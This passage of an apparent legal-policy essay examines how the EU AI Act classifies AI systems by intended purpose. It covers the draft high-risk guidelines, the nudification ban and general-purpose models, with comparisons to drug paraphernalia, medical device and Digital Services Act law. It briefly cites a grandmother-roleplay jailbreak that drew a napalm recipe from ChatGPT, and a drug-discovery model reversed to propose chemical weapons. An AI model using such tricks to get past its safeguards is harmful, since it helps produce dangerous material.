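Under paragraph 13 of the draft guidelines, the provider classifies its own system and the competent market surveillance authority supervises. If the same company developed both an assistant and the model inside it, the Digital Omnibus gives that supervision, with some exceptions, to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. National authorities supervise most other systems. Paragraph 14 restates how another party can become a provider under Article 25. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed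 on 23 July 2026, and the final text is due by the end of the year, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by 5 December 2026.

### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late. These are the main dates as amended:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
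| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A hiring tool that a company first sells in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while an identical tool that a rival first sells in January 2028 would not. The two tools are treated differently because of their sales history, which matters here only because the law needs a starting date.

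### One set of weights, three sets of documents

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and a company sells an open language model as three products. All three have the same weights, interface and surrounding software, and differ only in their documents.

The first product comes with a manual on scoring and ranking job applicants and is advertised as a way to get shorter shortlists. Its intended purpose is recruitment, which is on the Annex III list. Scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling, so the product is high-risk and no exception is available, even if the company argues that ranking only prepares for the recruiter's assessment.

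The second product is a general assistant. Its website advertises help with "any task at work", and no document limits its use or mentions hiring. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would make it high-risk too, because ranking applicants is feasible, as the first product shows, and easy to foresee in an office tool. If the final guidelines keep that paragraph and the courts accept it, the provider could not avoid this classification by arguing from Article 3(12) alone that hiring is not a specified use.

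The third is the same assistant, except that the manual, contract, usage policy and advertising all exclude hiring, and none of the examples involves job applicants. Hiring is then outside its intended purpose, so it doesn't make the product high-risk, and a customer who ranks applicants with it is misusing it. But hiring is only one entry in Annex III. If the company doesn't mention credit scoring or marking exams in its materials, the product is still high-risk under paragraph 12 because of those uses. To keep the product out of the high-risk class, the company would have to exclude every high-risk use just as consistently.

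The vendor could lose that classification without changing the software. If its marketing team posts a recruiter's testimonial on the website about how quickly she now gets through CVs, the exclusion in the contract is no longer enough to determine the risk class. And if a customer builds the third assistant into its own screening procedure, it may become the provider of a high-risk system.

An inspector who had only the three copies could not assign the classes, since the copies are identical. Inspection would help show whether ranking applicants is feasible, which is one part of the second case. Sales figures would not determine the class. If most buyers of the third product kept renewing because it ranks applicants well, an etiological theorist would say that ranking applicants had become its function. Under the draft, those buyers would still be misusing it, at least as long as the company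 did nothing to encourage them.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

The prohibition that began to apply on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

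For a provider, the new Article 5(1a) has two alternative conditions. Let *P* mean that producing such material is the system's intended purpose. Let *F* mean that the system's design, training or capabilities make it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. Let *S* mean that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Selling the system is then illegal if

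$$P \lor (F \land \neg S)$$

A system's purpose is therefore enough to ban it, but a system can also be banned without that purpose. Ability alone is never enough, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Missing safeguards matter only where the outcome is foreseeable, so a tool that can only produce bar charts doesn't need a nudity filter.

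The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when people try predictable ways around them. An inspector can test much of this by trying to make the system produce something forbidden. Two companies could sell the same image model with the same harmless manual, one with a working filter and the other without any protection, and only the second would break the law. The legal difference here comes from the software, whereas in the hiring case the software was identical and the difference came from the documents.

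For a deployer, the only test is purpose, meaning the intention behind the actual use, as in Neander's example of the shoe heel that becomes a hammer. A deployer who deliberately uses a system to make such material breaks the ban, even if the system is lawful and the deployer has got around its safeguards. The ban does not cover a deployer who uses a badly protected system to make landscapes and gets a forbidden image by accident.

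Some questions remain open, such as whether a filter is adequate if anyone can delete it from an open-source release. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The second condition for providers is somewhat similar to Beer's slogan, because a company is responsible for what its system predictably does, whatever the company says the system is for. But the legislators made the predictable outcome a separate ground for the ban instead of calling it a purpose. In paragraph 12 of its draft on high-risk systems, the Commission also relies on what a system can do and how people will predictably use it, but it counts the result as part of the intended purpose.

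## Whether a general-purpose model can be classified by purpose

The Commission's draft puts an unrestricted general assistant in the high-risk class by counting hiring, credit scoring and similar uses among its purposes. Some critics doubt that any such method can work, because they think a general-purpose model lacks the kind of purpose the AI Act relies on. Whether they are right depends partly on what "general purpose" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

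### Four meanings of "general purpose"

Some people use "general-purpose" to mean that a model has no purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023) describe the language model GPT-3 this way in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, which they wrote while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. In November 2021, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, drafted a clause under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

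Others mean that a general-purpose model has many purposes. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, asks whether ChatGPT is for answering questions, automating workflows or comforting people on a bad day, and answers, "Possibly all of them." *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that a product can become general by bundling several fixed-purpose tools or by doing tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. The purposes of a bundle are easy to count because somebody decided to include each tool, but nobody drew up a list of purposes for the open language model.

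Another possibility is that the model has one very broad purpose, such as following instructions or, in Ferrario's description of ChatGPT, generating text from prompts. Finally, the model might acquire a purpose only at deployment. DLA Piper takes this view of products like Microsoft Copilot, arguing that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use. But under Article 3(12) the provider defines the intended purpose, so the argument works only if the user becomes a provider under Article 25, which the firm says may happen.

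Each theory of function supports a different meaning. The table compares the open language model with a programmable computer, which is also general-purpose but which few people find puzzling.

| Theory | Open language model | Programmable computer |
|---|---|---|
| Neander's intentional theory | One broad purpose from the developer, and many more from users | One broad purpose from the maker, and many more from users |
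| ICE theory | One broad purpose under the developer's plan, and narrower ones supplied at deployment | Running programs, and narrower purposes supplied with each program |
| Etiological theory | One purpose or many, depending on why people keep copying it | One broad purpose, because people keep making computers to run any program |
| Causal-role theory | No purpose alone, and one supplied by each larger system | No purpose alone, and one supplied by each larger system |

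None of these theories implies that a model in use has no purpose. The causal-role theory comes closest, but only for a file that nobody has built into anything. The Council's clause makes more sense as a decision about who should have legal duties than as a description of the models.

The comparison with computers also shows why the broad purpose is less useful for a language model. A processor's manual specifies the correct result of every instruction, so a chip that adds 2 and 2 to get 5 is faulty whatever program it is running. But there is no manual that gives a language model's correct reply to "Which of these applicants should I interview?" A computer also can't rank applicants until somebody writes or buys a program for it, which is a visible act by an identifiable party. With a language model, a recruiter only has to paste in the CVs and type a one-sentence request. If purpose is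 set at deployment, that request is enough to set it, and the provider may never find out.

### The argument that the Act is incoherent

Boine and Rolnick argue that the EU built the Act around products with a predetermined purpose and then tried to add products without one. Their critique suggests a short argument, stricter than anything they write themselves:

1. The Act gives an AI system its risk class according to its purpose.
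2. A purpose can settle the class only if it is a limited set of uses, fixed before anyone uses the system.
3. A general-purpose model has no such set.
4. So a general-purpose model falls in no class, or in every class.

The Council tried versions of both outcomes. Its November 2021 text imposed no duties on general-purpose systems as such. In May 2022 it instead proposed requiring providers of systems that people might use in high-risk settings to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they expressly excluded those uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could simply write the exclusion into their terms of use. In November 2022 the Council left the details to a later measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days afterwards, and the European Parliament then proposed separate duties for the underlying models.

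The final Act regulates models separately, so its risk classes apply only to the products that companies build with them. A safety component can qualify as high-risk because its failure would endanger people, so purpose is not the only basis for putting a product in that class. The first premise is therefore too simple, but it still holds for most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring.

The second premise has two parts, and the demand for a limited set of uses is the weaker one. Let *P* be the set of uses that the provider intends, and *H* the set of high-risk uses in Annex III. If we leave the exceptions aside, a system is high-risk by this route when the two sets overlap:

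$$P \cap H \neq \varnothing$$

Applying this test requires a yes or no for each entry in *H*, not a full list of *P*. *H* is finite, and had 21 entries in the Commission's original proposal, according to Boine and Rolnick's table. A provider could intend its assistant for every legal use outside Annex III. *P* would then have no obvious limit, but the answer would be no for every entry in *H*.

The demand is more reasonable for the duties that follow from the class. Boine and Rolnick show that the intended purpose also determines how accurate a high-risk system must be, which tests it must pass, what data suit it and how long the provider keeps its logs. They compare AI with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use for drainage and reinforcement. The same fabric has to meet one European standard in a road and another in a dam. A fabric maker can prepare for both, but Boine and Rolnick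 argue that the provider of a general-purpose system can't prepare for every use, and that training it differently for each use would defeat the point of a general system.

They overstate the number of uses that matter, since the high-risk duties concern only those in *H*. But each use in *H* covers many situations. Testing how fairly a system ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal may reveal little about how fairly it ranks welders in Finland. So although an assistant advertised for everything is easy to classify, bringing it up to the standards of its class is very expensive.

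Contrary to the other part of the premise, a system can have a class without its purpose being fixed before use, because Article 25 allows a later party to change the purpose and thereby the class. But Boine and Rolnick are right that some duties presuppose that the purpose is chosen before the system is built. For example, a provider has to reduce risks through the system's design and choose training data that represent the people the system will assess. A company that decides to sell a finished language model for hiring can fine-tune, test and restrict it, but can't change the data used in its original training.

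Whether a general-purpose model lacks a limited set of uses depends on what "general purpose" means. If it means that the model has no purpose, *P* is empty and the products built on the model are not high-risk under Annex III. If it means that each product gets its purpose at deployment, the model has no limited set of uses, but the hiring pipeline does. If it means that the model has one broad purpose, the answer is unclear, because a developer can intend a broad use without intending every instance of it. For example, carrying a patient on a stretcher is a way of carrying a load, but a manufacturer that intends its vans to carry loads may not intend them to be used as ambulances.

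The argument therefore points to a practical problem without proving that the Act is incoherent. Boine and Rolnick describe the problem as a stalemate. The developer can't meet duties that depend on a use it doesn't know about, and the school or local authority that chooses the use lacks the training data, technical information and money to meet them. Boine and Rolnick predicted that many such bodies would either ignore the rules or avoid general-purpose systems in high-risk settings. Where the original provider has to cooperate with a new one, its cooperation helps with the missing information but not with the cost.

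### The dispute over paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, like the Council's text of May 2022, brings a general-purpose system under the high-risk rules unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. The new draft also requires the exclusion to be consistent across all the provider's materials. When the consultation on the draft closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared it would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

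BSA, a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, makes one of the fullest objections in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). It says that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants the Commission to take contractual limits into account and give examples of sufficient limits. It also proposes that a system stay out of the high-risk class if the provider presents it as general-purpose and clearly says it was not specifically developed for high-risk uses.

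The claim that paragraph 12 would eliminate general-purpose AI systems is too strong. An assistant whose provider consistently rules out every use in Annex III can still write poems, correct code and plan holidays, so it remains a general-purpose AI system under Article 3(66). Paragraph 12 would only stop providers from selling an assistant for all uses without meeting the high-risk duties.

Dantas makes a similar reply in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He is an expert for a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside expertise. He accuses the industry of misrepresenting paragraph 12, which does not make a system high-risk merely for being capable. Providers can comply for the high-risk uses, comply for the whole system or build a version that blocks those uses. He thinks they clearly know how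 to block uses, because they already train their models to refuse to help with bombs and biological weapons.

Fencing is harder than that comparison suggests. A request for a bomb recipe is usually easy to recognize, but Boine and Rolnick describe a user who got a napalm recipe from ChatGPT in its early months by pretending to miss a grandmother who used to recite it. A request to rank applicants can look like harmless office work, such as "Which of these ten texts best matches this description?" A model trained to refuse every such request would also refuse harmless ones, such as matching recipes to a diet.

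But paragraph 12 doesn't require refusals, so a provider can meet the European Commission's demand for consistent limits without changing the model. This makes the paragraph easier to comply with than Dantas's examples suggest, but also weaker, because the assistant may still be able to rank applicants.

Small developers have a different interest in paragraph 12. ACT | The App Association's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cites it in asking the Commission to confirm that a system's class depends on its stated purpose, not on what the model inside it could theoretically do. If a company turns the open language model into a homework helper and describes it narrowly, the product should not be classed as high-risk just because the same model can assess asylum claims. If the app also marks exams, its own purpose makes it high-risk.

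BSA's other main argument is that providers often can't see or control what customers do with a general system, so any customer who puts it to a high-risk use has changed its purpose and should answer for the result. This is fair for a large employer that builds the system into its recruitment process, but harsher on a small firm that takes on a provider's duties because its owner pasted in three CVs. BSA's approach would also let a provider advertise an assistant for "any task at work" and take no responsibility for the tasks its customers choose.

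### Foreseeable use and misuse

Paragraph 10 of the draft distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, but in paragraph 12 the Commission counts some foreseeable uses as intended, which may erase the distinction.

Let *F* be the uses that a provider can reasonably foresee. Foreseeable misuse is then whatever is in *F* but not in *P*:

$$M = F \setminus P$$

Paragraph 12 adds only high-risk uses to *P*, and only where the provider's materials don't rule them out. If every foreseeable use counted as intended, *M* would be empty and Article 3(13) would define something that never occurs.

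The distinction between purpose and misuse therefore holds wherever the provider has drawn it. BSA's proposal would blur it, because if every high-risk use by a customer changes the system's purpose, a customer who uses a general assistant for hiring gives it a new purpose and cannot be misusing it.

A better objection to paragraph 12 is that it stretches the word "intended", though how far depends on what the provider has said. "Any task at work" includes hiring, so a provider who advertises an assistant in those words has little ground to object if the Commission reads them literally. But if a provider describes its assistant as "useful in every department", gives examples about emails and reports, and never considers hiring, the Commission would be attributing an intention that nobody had. The draft also says that high-risk uses count "in particular" where they are feasible and foreseeable,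 which seems to allow counting a use that is neither. Deleting "in particular" would fix this by making both conditions compulsory.

Foreseeability is also an unreliable standard for models whose developers keep discovering new abilities. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who used a large language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Few people would have predicted that use from a description of a text generator. Once someone publishes such a use, every provider can foresee it, so somebody else's experiment may broaden the purpose of a product that hasn't changed.

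The Commission still has a reason to stretch the word's meaning. If *P* included only the uses that a provider had specifically named, a company could sell an assistant to thousands of personnel departments, say nothing about hiring, and have no high-risk duties for their most predictable use of it. A separate ground for foreseeable outcomes, like the one in the ban on nudification systems, would be cleaner, but adding it would require amending the Act, and guidelines can only interpret the Act.

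### A class for the whole product

Someone who thinks that identical weights must have identical classes will still find the Act incoherent. The obvious reply is that the class never belonged to the weights. It belongs to a product consisting of the weights, the software around them, the provider's documents and the setting for which the provider supplies it. If *w* stands for the weights and software and *d* for the documents and setting, then the class is a function of both:

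$$\text{class}(w, d_1) \neq \text{class}(w, d_2)$$

This is consistent, just as it is consistent to hold a fabric to one standard in a road and another in a dam. It would be contradictory only if the same *w* with the same *d* were both high-risk and not high-risk.

The reply is convincing when *d* exists and is honest. But if someone uploads a weight file to a public website under an invented name, with no description, the file alone has no risk class, although the rules for general-purpose models may apply to it. This leaves a gap in the classification but does not make it contradictory. A company that later builds a hiring tool from the file will normally fill the gap by becoming the tool's provider.

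Suppose the uploader adds a simple chat window but still writes no instructions, terms or advertising. The download is an AI system, but paragraph 12 doesn't apply, because no materials present the system as broadly applicable. Read literally, Article 3(12) gives it no intended purpose, so it isn't high-risk. An identical product would be high-risk if its website presented it as broadly applicable. A court might treat the open-ended chat window as such a presentation, but the Commission doesn't list interfaces among the relevant materials.

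A model's weights can also circulate without its documents. Boine and Rolnick mention Meta's language model Llama, whose weights leaked, letting anyone use or modify them. People who download a leaked copy have made no agreement with the developer and may never see its usage policy. Technical restrictions are weaker too, since anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals. Dantas notes that the Act barely addresses whether open-weight models should be treated differently from closed ones, and that the answer affects how authorities could enforce any of these rules.

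Providers who write their documents to suit themselves are a more common problem. Article 3(12) catches careless providers, whose advertising contradicts their terms. A careful provider can remove every mention of hiring, sell the assistant to personnel departments anyway, and leave its customers to break the terms. The Act still assigns the system a definite class, but that class no longer matches the use the provider expects, and the duties fall on employers who are worse placed to meet them. Authorities could check which departments the sales staff visit, what the support team helps customers do, and whether the company ever enforces its exclusion of hiring. This would show whether the provider wrote its documents sincerely, but Article 3(12) refers only to information that the provider supplies.

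### Purposes that someone can test or negotiate

Several philosophers of technology have proposed ways to make purposes more precise. Ferrario starts from the question of when two AI systems count as the same one, which matters when an authority has to decide whether a safety test or a recall of one product also covers another. The answer adapts a theory by Carrara and Vermaas called "function+", which identifies an artifact by its function together with the context that determines what it means to work properly. Two AI systems are the same at a given time if they share three things:

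- a techno-function, meaning what their designers built them to do;
- a trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements they must meet in their setting, such as accuracy or fairness;
- a trustworthiness level, meaning how well they currently meet those requirements.

Ferrario's earlier paper, *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, has a toy example of a level that depends only on accuracy:

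$$\tau(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if accuracy} \geq 0.9 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.7 \leq \text{accuracy} < 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this function, two tumour networks that are 91% and 95% accurate have the same level, while a third that is 89% accurate has a lower level. The networks could have entirely different weights and still count as the same system. But the hospital's file and the chip maker's file from the duplicate test would count as different systems, because people built them into products with different functions.

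This makes the reply about whole products more exact. The same weights can be part of two systems because the systems differ in function or in what their settings require. It also gives an auditor something to check, since Ferrario wants providers to document a system's purpose, context, target population and explicit exclusions, and to test its functions against that description. "An assistant for personnel departments" is too vague to test. An inspector can test "Drafts job advertisements from a manager's notes, and is not for use with documents about applicants" by giving the system both kinds of document and seeing what it does.

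The test would show the inspector whether the system can do what the provider describes and whether it resists what the provider excludes, but not whether the provider meant the exclusion. The identity criterion doesn't establish the purpose either, because it requires the function as an input.

General-purpose systems pose a further difficulty because designers can describe a function at any level of detail. The earlier paper accepts this and treats more detailed descriptions as defining smaller kinds within larger ones. But the level of detail can change the legal class. "Generating text from prompts" is not in Annex III, while "generating a ranking of applicants from their CVs" is. Ferrario admits that intended use is vague for generative systems, and recommends also documenting what users do with them and the social roles they take on, such as virtual therapist. That would help, but the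 law still needs a rule about how much detail is enough. One workable rule would be to require enough detail to determine whether the system falls under each entry in Annex III.

In *Leveraging teleological explanation to support general-purpose AI assessment*, Fumagalli and Ferrario (2025) observe that calling an AI product general-purpose sometimes leaves its purpose unclear. They suggest clarifying it through teleological explanation, which explains a thing by what it is for. They also want to use such explanations to compare AI systems and design benchmarks. (This is R. Ferrario, not Andrea Ferrario, who proposed the identity criterion.)

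Negotiation suits a buyer and a seller who want the same thing. A hospital and a software company could agree that an assistant is for summarising discharge letters, choose tests for that task and ignore its ability to write poetry. Both would then know what counts as a failure. Negotiation is a poor way to decide a system's legal class, because the buyer and the seller may both save money by agreeing that a ranking tool is only "an aid to reading". The applicants it ranks, whom the high-risk rules exist to protect, have no part in the negotiation. A regulator could take part on their behalf or limit what the parties may agree, but then the regulator's rule would determine the class.

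### Ability as a substitute for purpose

The remaining option is to classify a general-purpose system by its capabilities instead of its purpose. Identical weights in identical software would then always be in the same class, regardless of their documentation, and a provider could not change the class by rewriting a website. The Act already takes this approach to general-purpose models.

Ability is a good basis for regulation when it is dangerous in itself. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who took an open-source drug discovery model, reversed how it treated toxicity, and generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Because the model's stated purpose was harmless, a law based only on purpose would have missed the danger. Such a law can also miss some everyday harms. Lawyers who used a chatbot to draft a court filing cited cases that did not exist, but Annex III does not include helping a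 lawyer to write.

A model's abilities are a poor basis for rules about hiring. Any good language model can compare a CV with a job description, so classifying by ability would make nearly every assistant high-risk, including one that a novelist uses to check spelling. The harm in hiring comes mainly from employers relying on the ranking, not from the model's ability to produce it. A regulator who knows only that a system can rank applicants also can't say what the duties should be, including how accurate the system must be and for which jobs and applicants.

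Measuring ability is difficult too. Boine and Rolnick point out that nobody can try every input in every context, and that a test result may be out of date as soon as the provider updates the system. Computing power is easier to measure but only loosely related to risk. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), written for a think-tank project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, argues that the Act's thresholds may soon be a poor guide. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability, while its own training takes far less computation.

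Dantas recommends applying both tests in parallel, with high-risk duties based on a system's use and systemic-risk duties based on its model's capability. This is the most sensible of the proposals because the two tests address different dangers. A model's capability can show that it needs safeguards against helping to make weapons before anyone has chosen a use for it. Testing for purpose can identify which applicants, pupils or patients a particular product will affect, and what it has to get right for them.

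Even this combination will be harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Meyers and colleagues argue that agents don't fit the category of high-risk systems or general-purpose models, because they work across changing tasks and much of the risk depends on how people deploy them. A manager might ask a general agent to "fill the vacancy in accounts by Friday", and the agent might rank the applicants as one step, although neither the provider's documents nor the manager's request mentioned ranking. Meyers and colleagues recommend relying more on duties to share information after a product is on the market, when uses like this come to light.

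## How other laws infer purpose from an object's design

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose refers only to what the provider has said or written. Other laws let courts and regulators examine the product as well. Sellers of drug pipes and makers of medical equipment have long had reasons to misdescribe their goods, and legislators have disagreed about how much a product's design should count when it contradicts the label.

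### Pipes, scales and likely use

In 1986, the US Congress banned the sale of drug paraphernalia, which it defined as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The definition doesn't specify whose intention matters, a question that reached the US Supreme Court in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). Officers had searched a shop and its owner's home and seized items including pipes, bongs, scales, drug diluents and advertisements, according to the Court's syllabus. The owner and the business argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's state of mind.

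The Court disagreed and read the phrase as an objective standard. An item is "primarily intended" for use with drugs if customers in general are likely to use it that way, and "designed for use" refers to the features its manufacturer gave it. A bong meets the design standard whatever its seller thinks, because its other uses, such as holding flowers, are contrived. Prosecutors must also prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs.

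Little else about the seller's state of mind is relevant. In an appeals court decision published on Justia, a shopkeeper named Myers tried to show that distributors and similar businesses had told him his stock was legal. The trial judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant, and the appeals court upheld that ruling.

Courts can also look beyond the object to other evidence listed in the statute, including instructions, advertising, how a shop displays an item and the item's legitimate uses in the community. Such evidence matters most for ordinary tools. The legal database Midpage summarises a forfeiture case in which the claimant, Little, said that the goods were for lawful uses only and that signs warned customers against illegal ones. The court considered this irrelevant for items objectively designed for drug use and granted their forfeiture. But it left the grinders and scales for a later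 decision on the facts, because their design did not settle their purpose.

Likely use is a prediction of what buyers will do with an object, which can differ from the object's purpose. Most of the paper clips in Eaton's example never held papers together, so under a likely-use test, paper clips might count as being for something else. Identical scales may also count as kitchen equipment in one shop and drug paraphernalia in another, because the shops have different customers.

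### Objective intent in US medical law

Whether a product counts as a drug or medical device in the United States depends largely on its intended use. For devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines intended use in 21 CFR 801.4 as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include what they say, the product's "design or composition" and the circumstances of its distribution.

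The intention is still the firm's, whereas likely use in the paraphernalia cases depends on customers. "Objective" means that the FDA can infer the firm's intention from outward evidence and need not accept the firm's own account.

The FDA added the words "design or composition" in its final rule *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). Industry groups had wanted the agency to consider only promotional claims. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long awaited intended use rule*, the agency replied that nothing in the statute required such a narrow approach. JD Supra's *If FDA Can Read Your Mind* reports that the agency may use a product's characteristics to decide whether a firm intends it to affect the body. If a company sells capsules labelled "room fragrance" that each contain a standard dose of a blood-pressure drug, their composition is good evidence against the label, because nobody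 needs a measured dose of that drug to scent a room.

The 2021 rule also limited what a firm's knowledge can prove. Doctors often prescribe products for uses the FDA has not approved. The old regulation had a sentence, quoted by LexBlog, that required a manufacturer who knew about such uses to provide adequate labelling for them. The FDA deleted this sentence, which, taken literally, meant that a company could acquire new duties by learning what doctors were doing. According to Outsourced Pharma (2021), knowledge of an unlabelled use can still be evidence of intent, but a firm's knowledge that health care providers use a device in this way is not enough by itself if the FDA has already authorised the device or exempted it from review.

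This is much more lenient than paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, under which a merely foreseeable use can count as intended. However, the proviso would not protect a developer who learned that doctors were using its ordinary chatbot to diagnose patients, because the FDA has never authorised the chatbot as a device.

Mondaq's *New intended use rule finalized* describes objections that design evidence goes beyond the statute and that the rule punishes truthful speech. The FDA answered that treating design as evidence was its longstanding policy and that it used speech only as evidence of intent. In practice, intent can still be hard to infer from a design, because the design may suit an approved use and an unapproved one equally well. A surgical laser powerful enough for an approved operation may also be powerful enough for unapproved ones, so its power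 doesn't show which operations the manufacturer intended.

### What the manufacturer says in EU medical law

EU law on medical devices gives the manufacturer's statements more weight. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) describes *Brain Products* (C-219/11), a 2012 case about ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. The Dutch company BioSemi sold it to cognitive scientists for research, not for diagnosis or treatment. A competitor argued that BioSemi needed to certify it as a medical device because the directive then in force covered equipment for investigating physiological processes.

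The Court of Justice of the EU held that equipment for recording brain activity is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The recorder's design could not have settled the case, because a neurologist could have used the same recorder to examine patients. A comment published in Hospital Pharmacy Europe after the ruling points out that a more literal reading of the medical devices directive could have covered toothbrushes and false nails.

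The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had suggested an exception. According to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*, he thought a product that by its nature has only medical uses should count as a medical device even if its manufacturer doesn't call it one. But he didn't want to rely on objective factors alone, because companies would then be unable to market equipment designed for research. According to the comment in Hospital Pharmacy Europe, it is still an open question after the judgment whether a product with only medical uses counts as a medical device if its label says it is non-medical.

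The Court applied the same approach to software in *Snitem* (C-329/16, Fourth Chamber, 7 December 2017), a case about French certification rules for programs that help doctors prescribe drugs. Lexgo's *Court of Justice finds prescription support software to be a medical device* explains that software must meet two conditions to count as a medical device, one about its objective and one about the action that results. The purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical (Taylor Wessing, 2018), so using a program in a hospital is not enough.

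The Court held that software is a medical device if it uses a particular patient's data to detect, for example, dangerous drug interactions or excessive doses. Portolano Cavallo's *EUCJ's ruling on the classification of software as medical devices* (2017) notes that this classification applies "in respect of that function". If a hospital program both checks doses and schedules staff, the dose checker can therefore be a medical device without the scheduler being one.

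In July 2026, the Court gave the product itself a clearer role in deciding what counts as a medical device. The case, *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), concerned unprinted hospital wristbands. Osborne Clarke reports that the manufacturer's statement of purpose is only one element of the definition. According to Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device*, the manufacturer must give the product a medical purpose, and the product must objectively perform a medical function. Sidley expects the ruling to help with borderline software and AI tools.

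Examining a product can therefore defeat its manufacturer's claim that it is a medical device, but a medical function alone does not make it one. The tumour network that learned to react to a scanner's mark can't reliably detect tumours in other hospitals. If "performs" in the second part of the test meant "performs successfully", the network might escape medical device law because it was defective, which would defeat the point of a safety law. It makes more sense to ask whether the product's task is medical, regardless of how well the product does it.

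### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, classifies services mainly by what people can do with them. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Act's definition of a search engine, which covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites" and return results in any format. The provider's intentions are not part of this definition. A search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU faces stricter duties if the Commission designates it as "very large".

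On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. According to the full press release, ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' health.

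Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, approves of this reasoning because it considers what users can do now rather than what OpenAI originally built or marketed. ChatGPT began as a chatbot that answered from its training. OpenAI later added web search, which now starts automatically when needed, so users no longer have to select a search mode. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* likewise concludes that a service's function matters more than its label.

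It is less clear whether the Commission classified all of ChatGPT or only its search function. The press release names the whole service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. They compare the decision with Snapchat's designation, but by their account that covered Snapchat's social network and not its messaging, which suggests a narrower reading. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives a similar example, WhatsApp, which the Commission designated because of its Channels feature.

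*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) follows a Politico report that the designation covers retrieval but not most conversation. On this reading, asking for the names of local election candidates would fall under the new duties, but discussing which of them to vote for might not. The user figures also cover only search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly EU users of "ChatGPT search" for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from the 159.1 million the Commission relied on.

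The Commission gave the label to ChatGPT as a service, but did so because of one function, and it has not settled how far the duties extend to its other functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of them.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued for a broader classification in *Between search and platform*. They think a language model without web access resembles a search engine, because people use it to find information and it draws on patterns learned from much of the internet. They also compare ChatGPT to an online platform because it hosts custom versions that users create. But answering a question is different from searching "in principle, all websites", and if the resemblance were enough, an encyclopedia on a disc would nearly qualify as a search engine. The Commission's reliance on actual web searches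 is easier to defend and to check.

### When design is good evidence

A "research only" label has a different effect in each of these areas of law.

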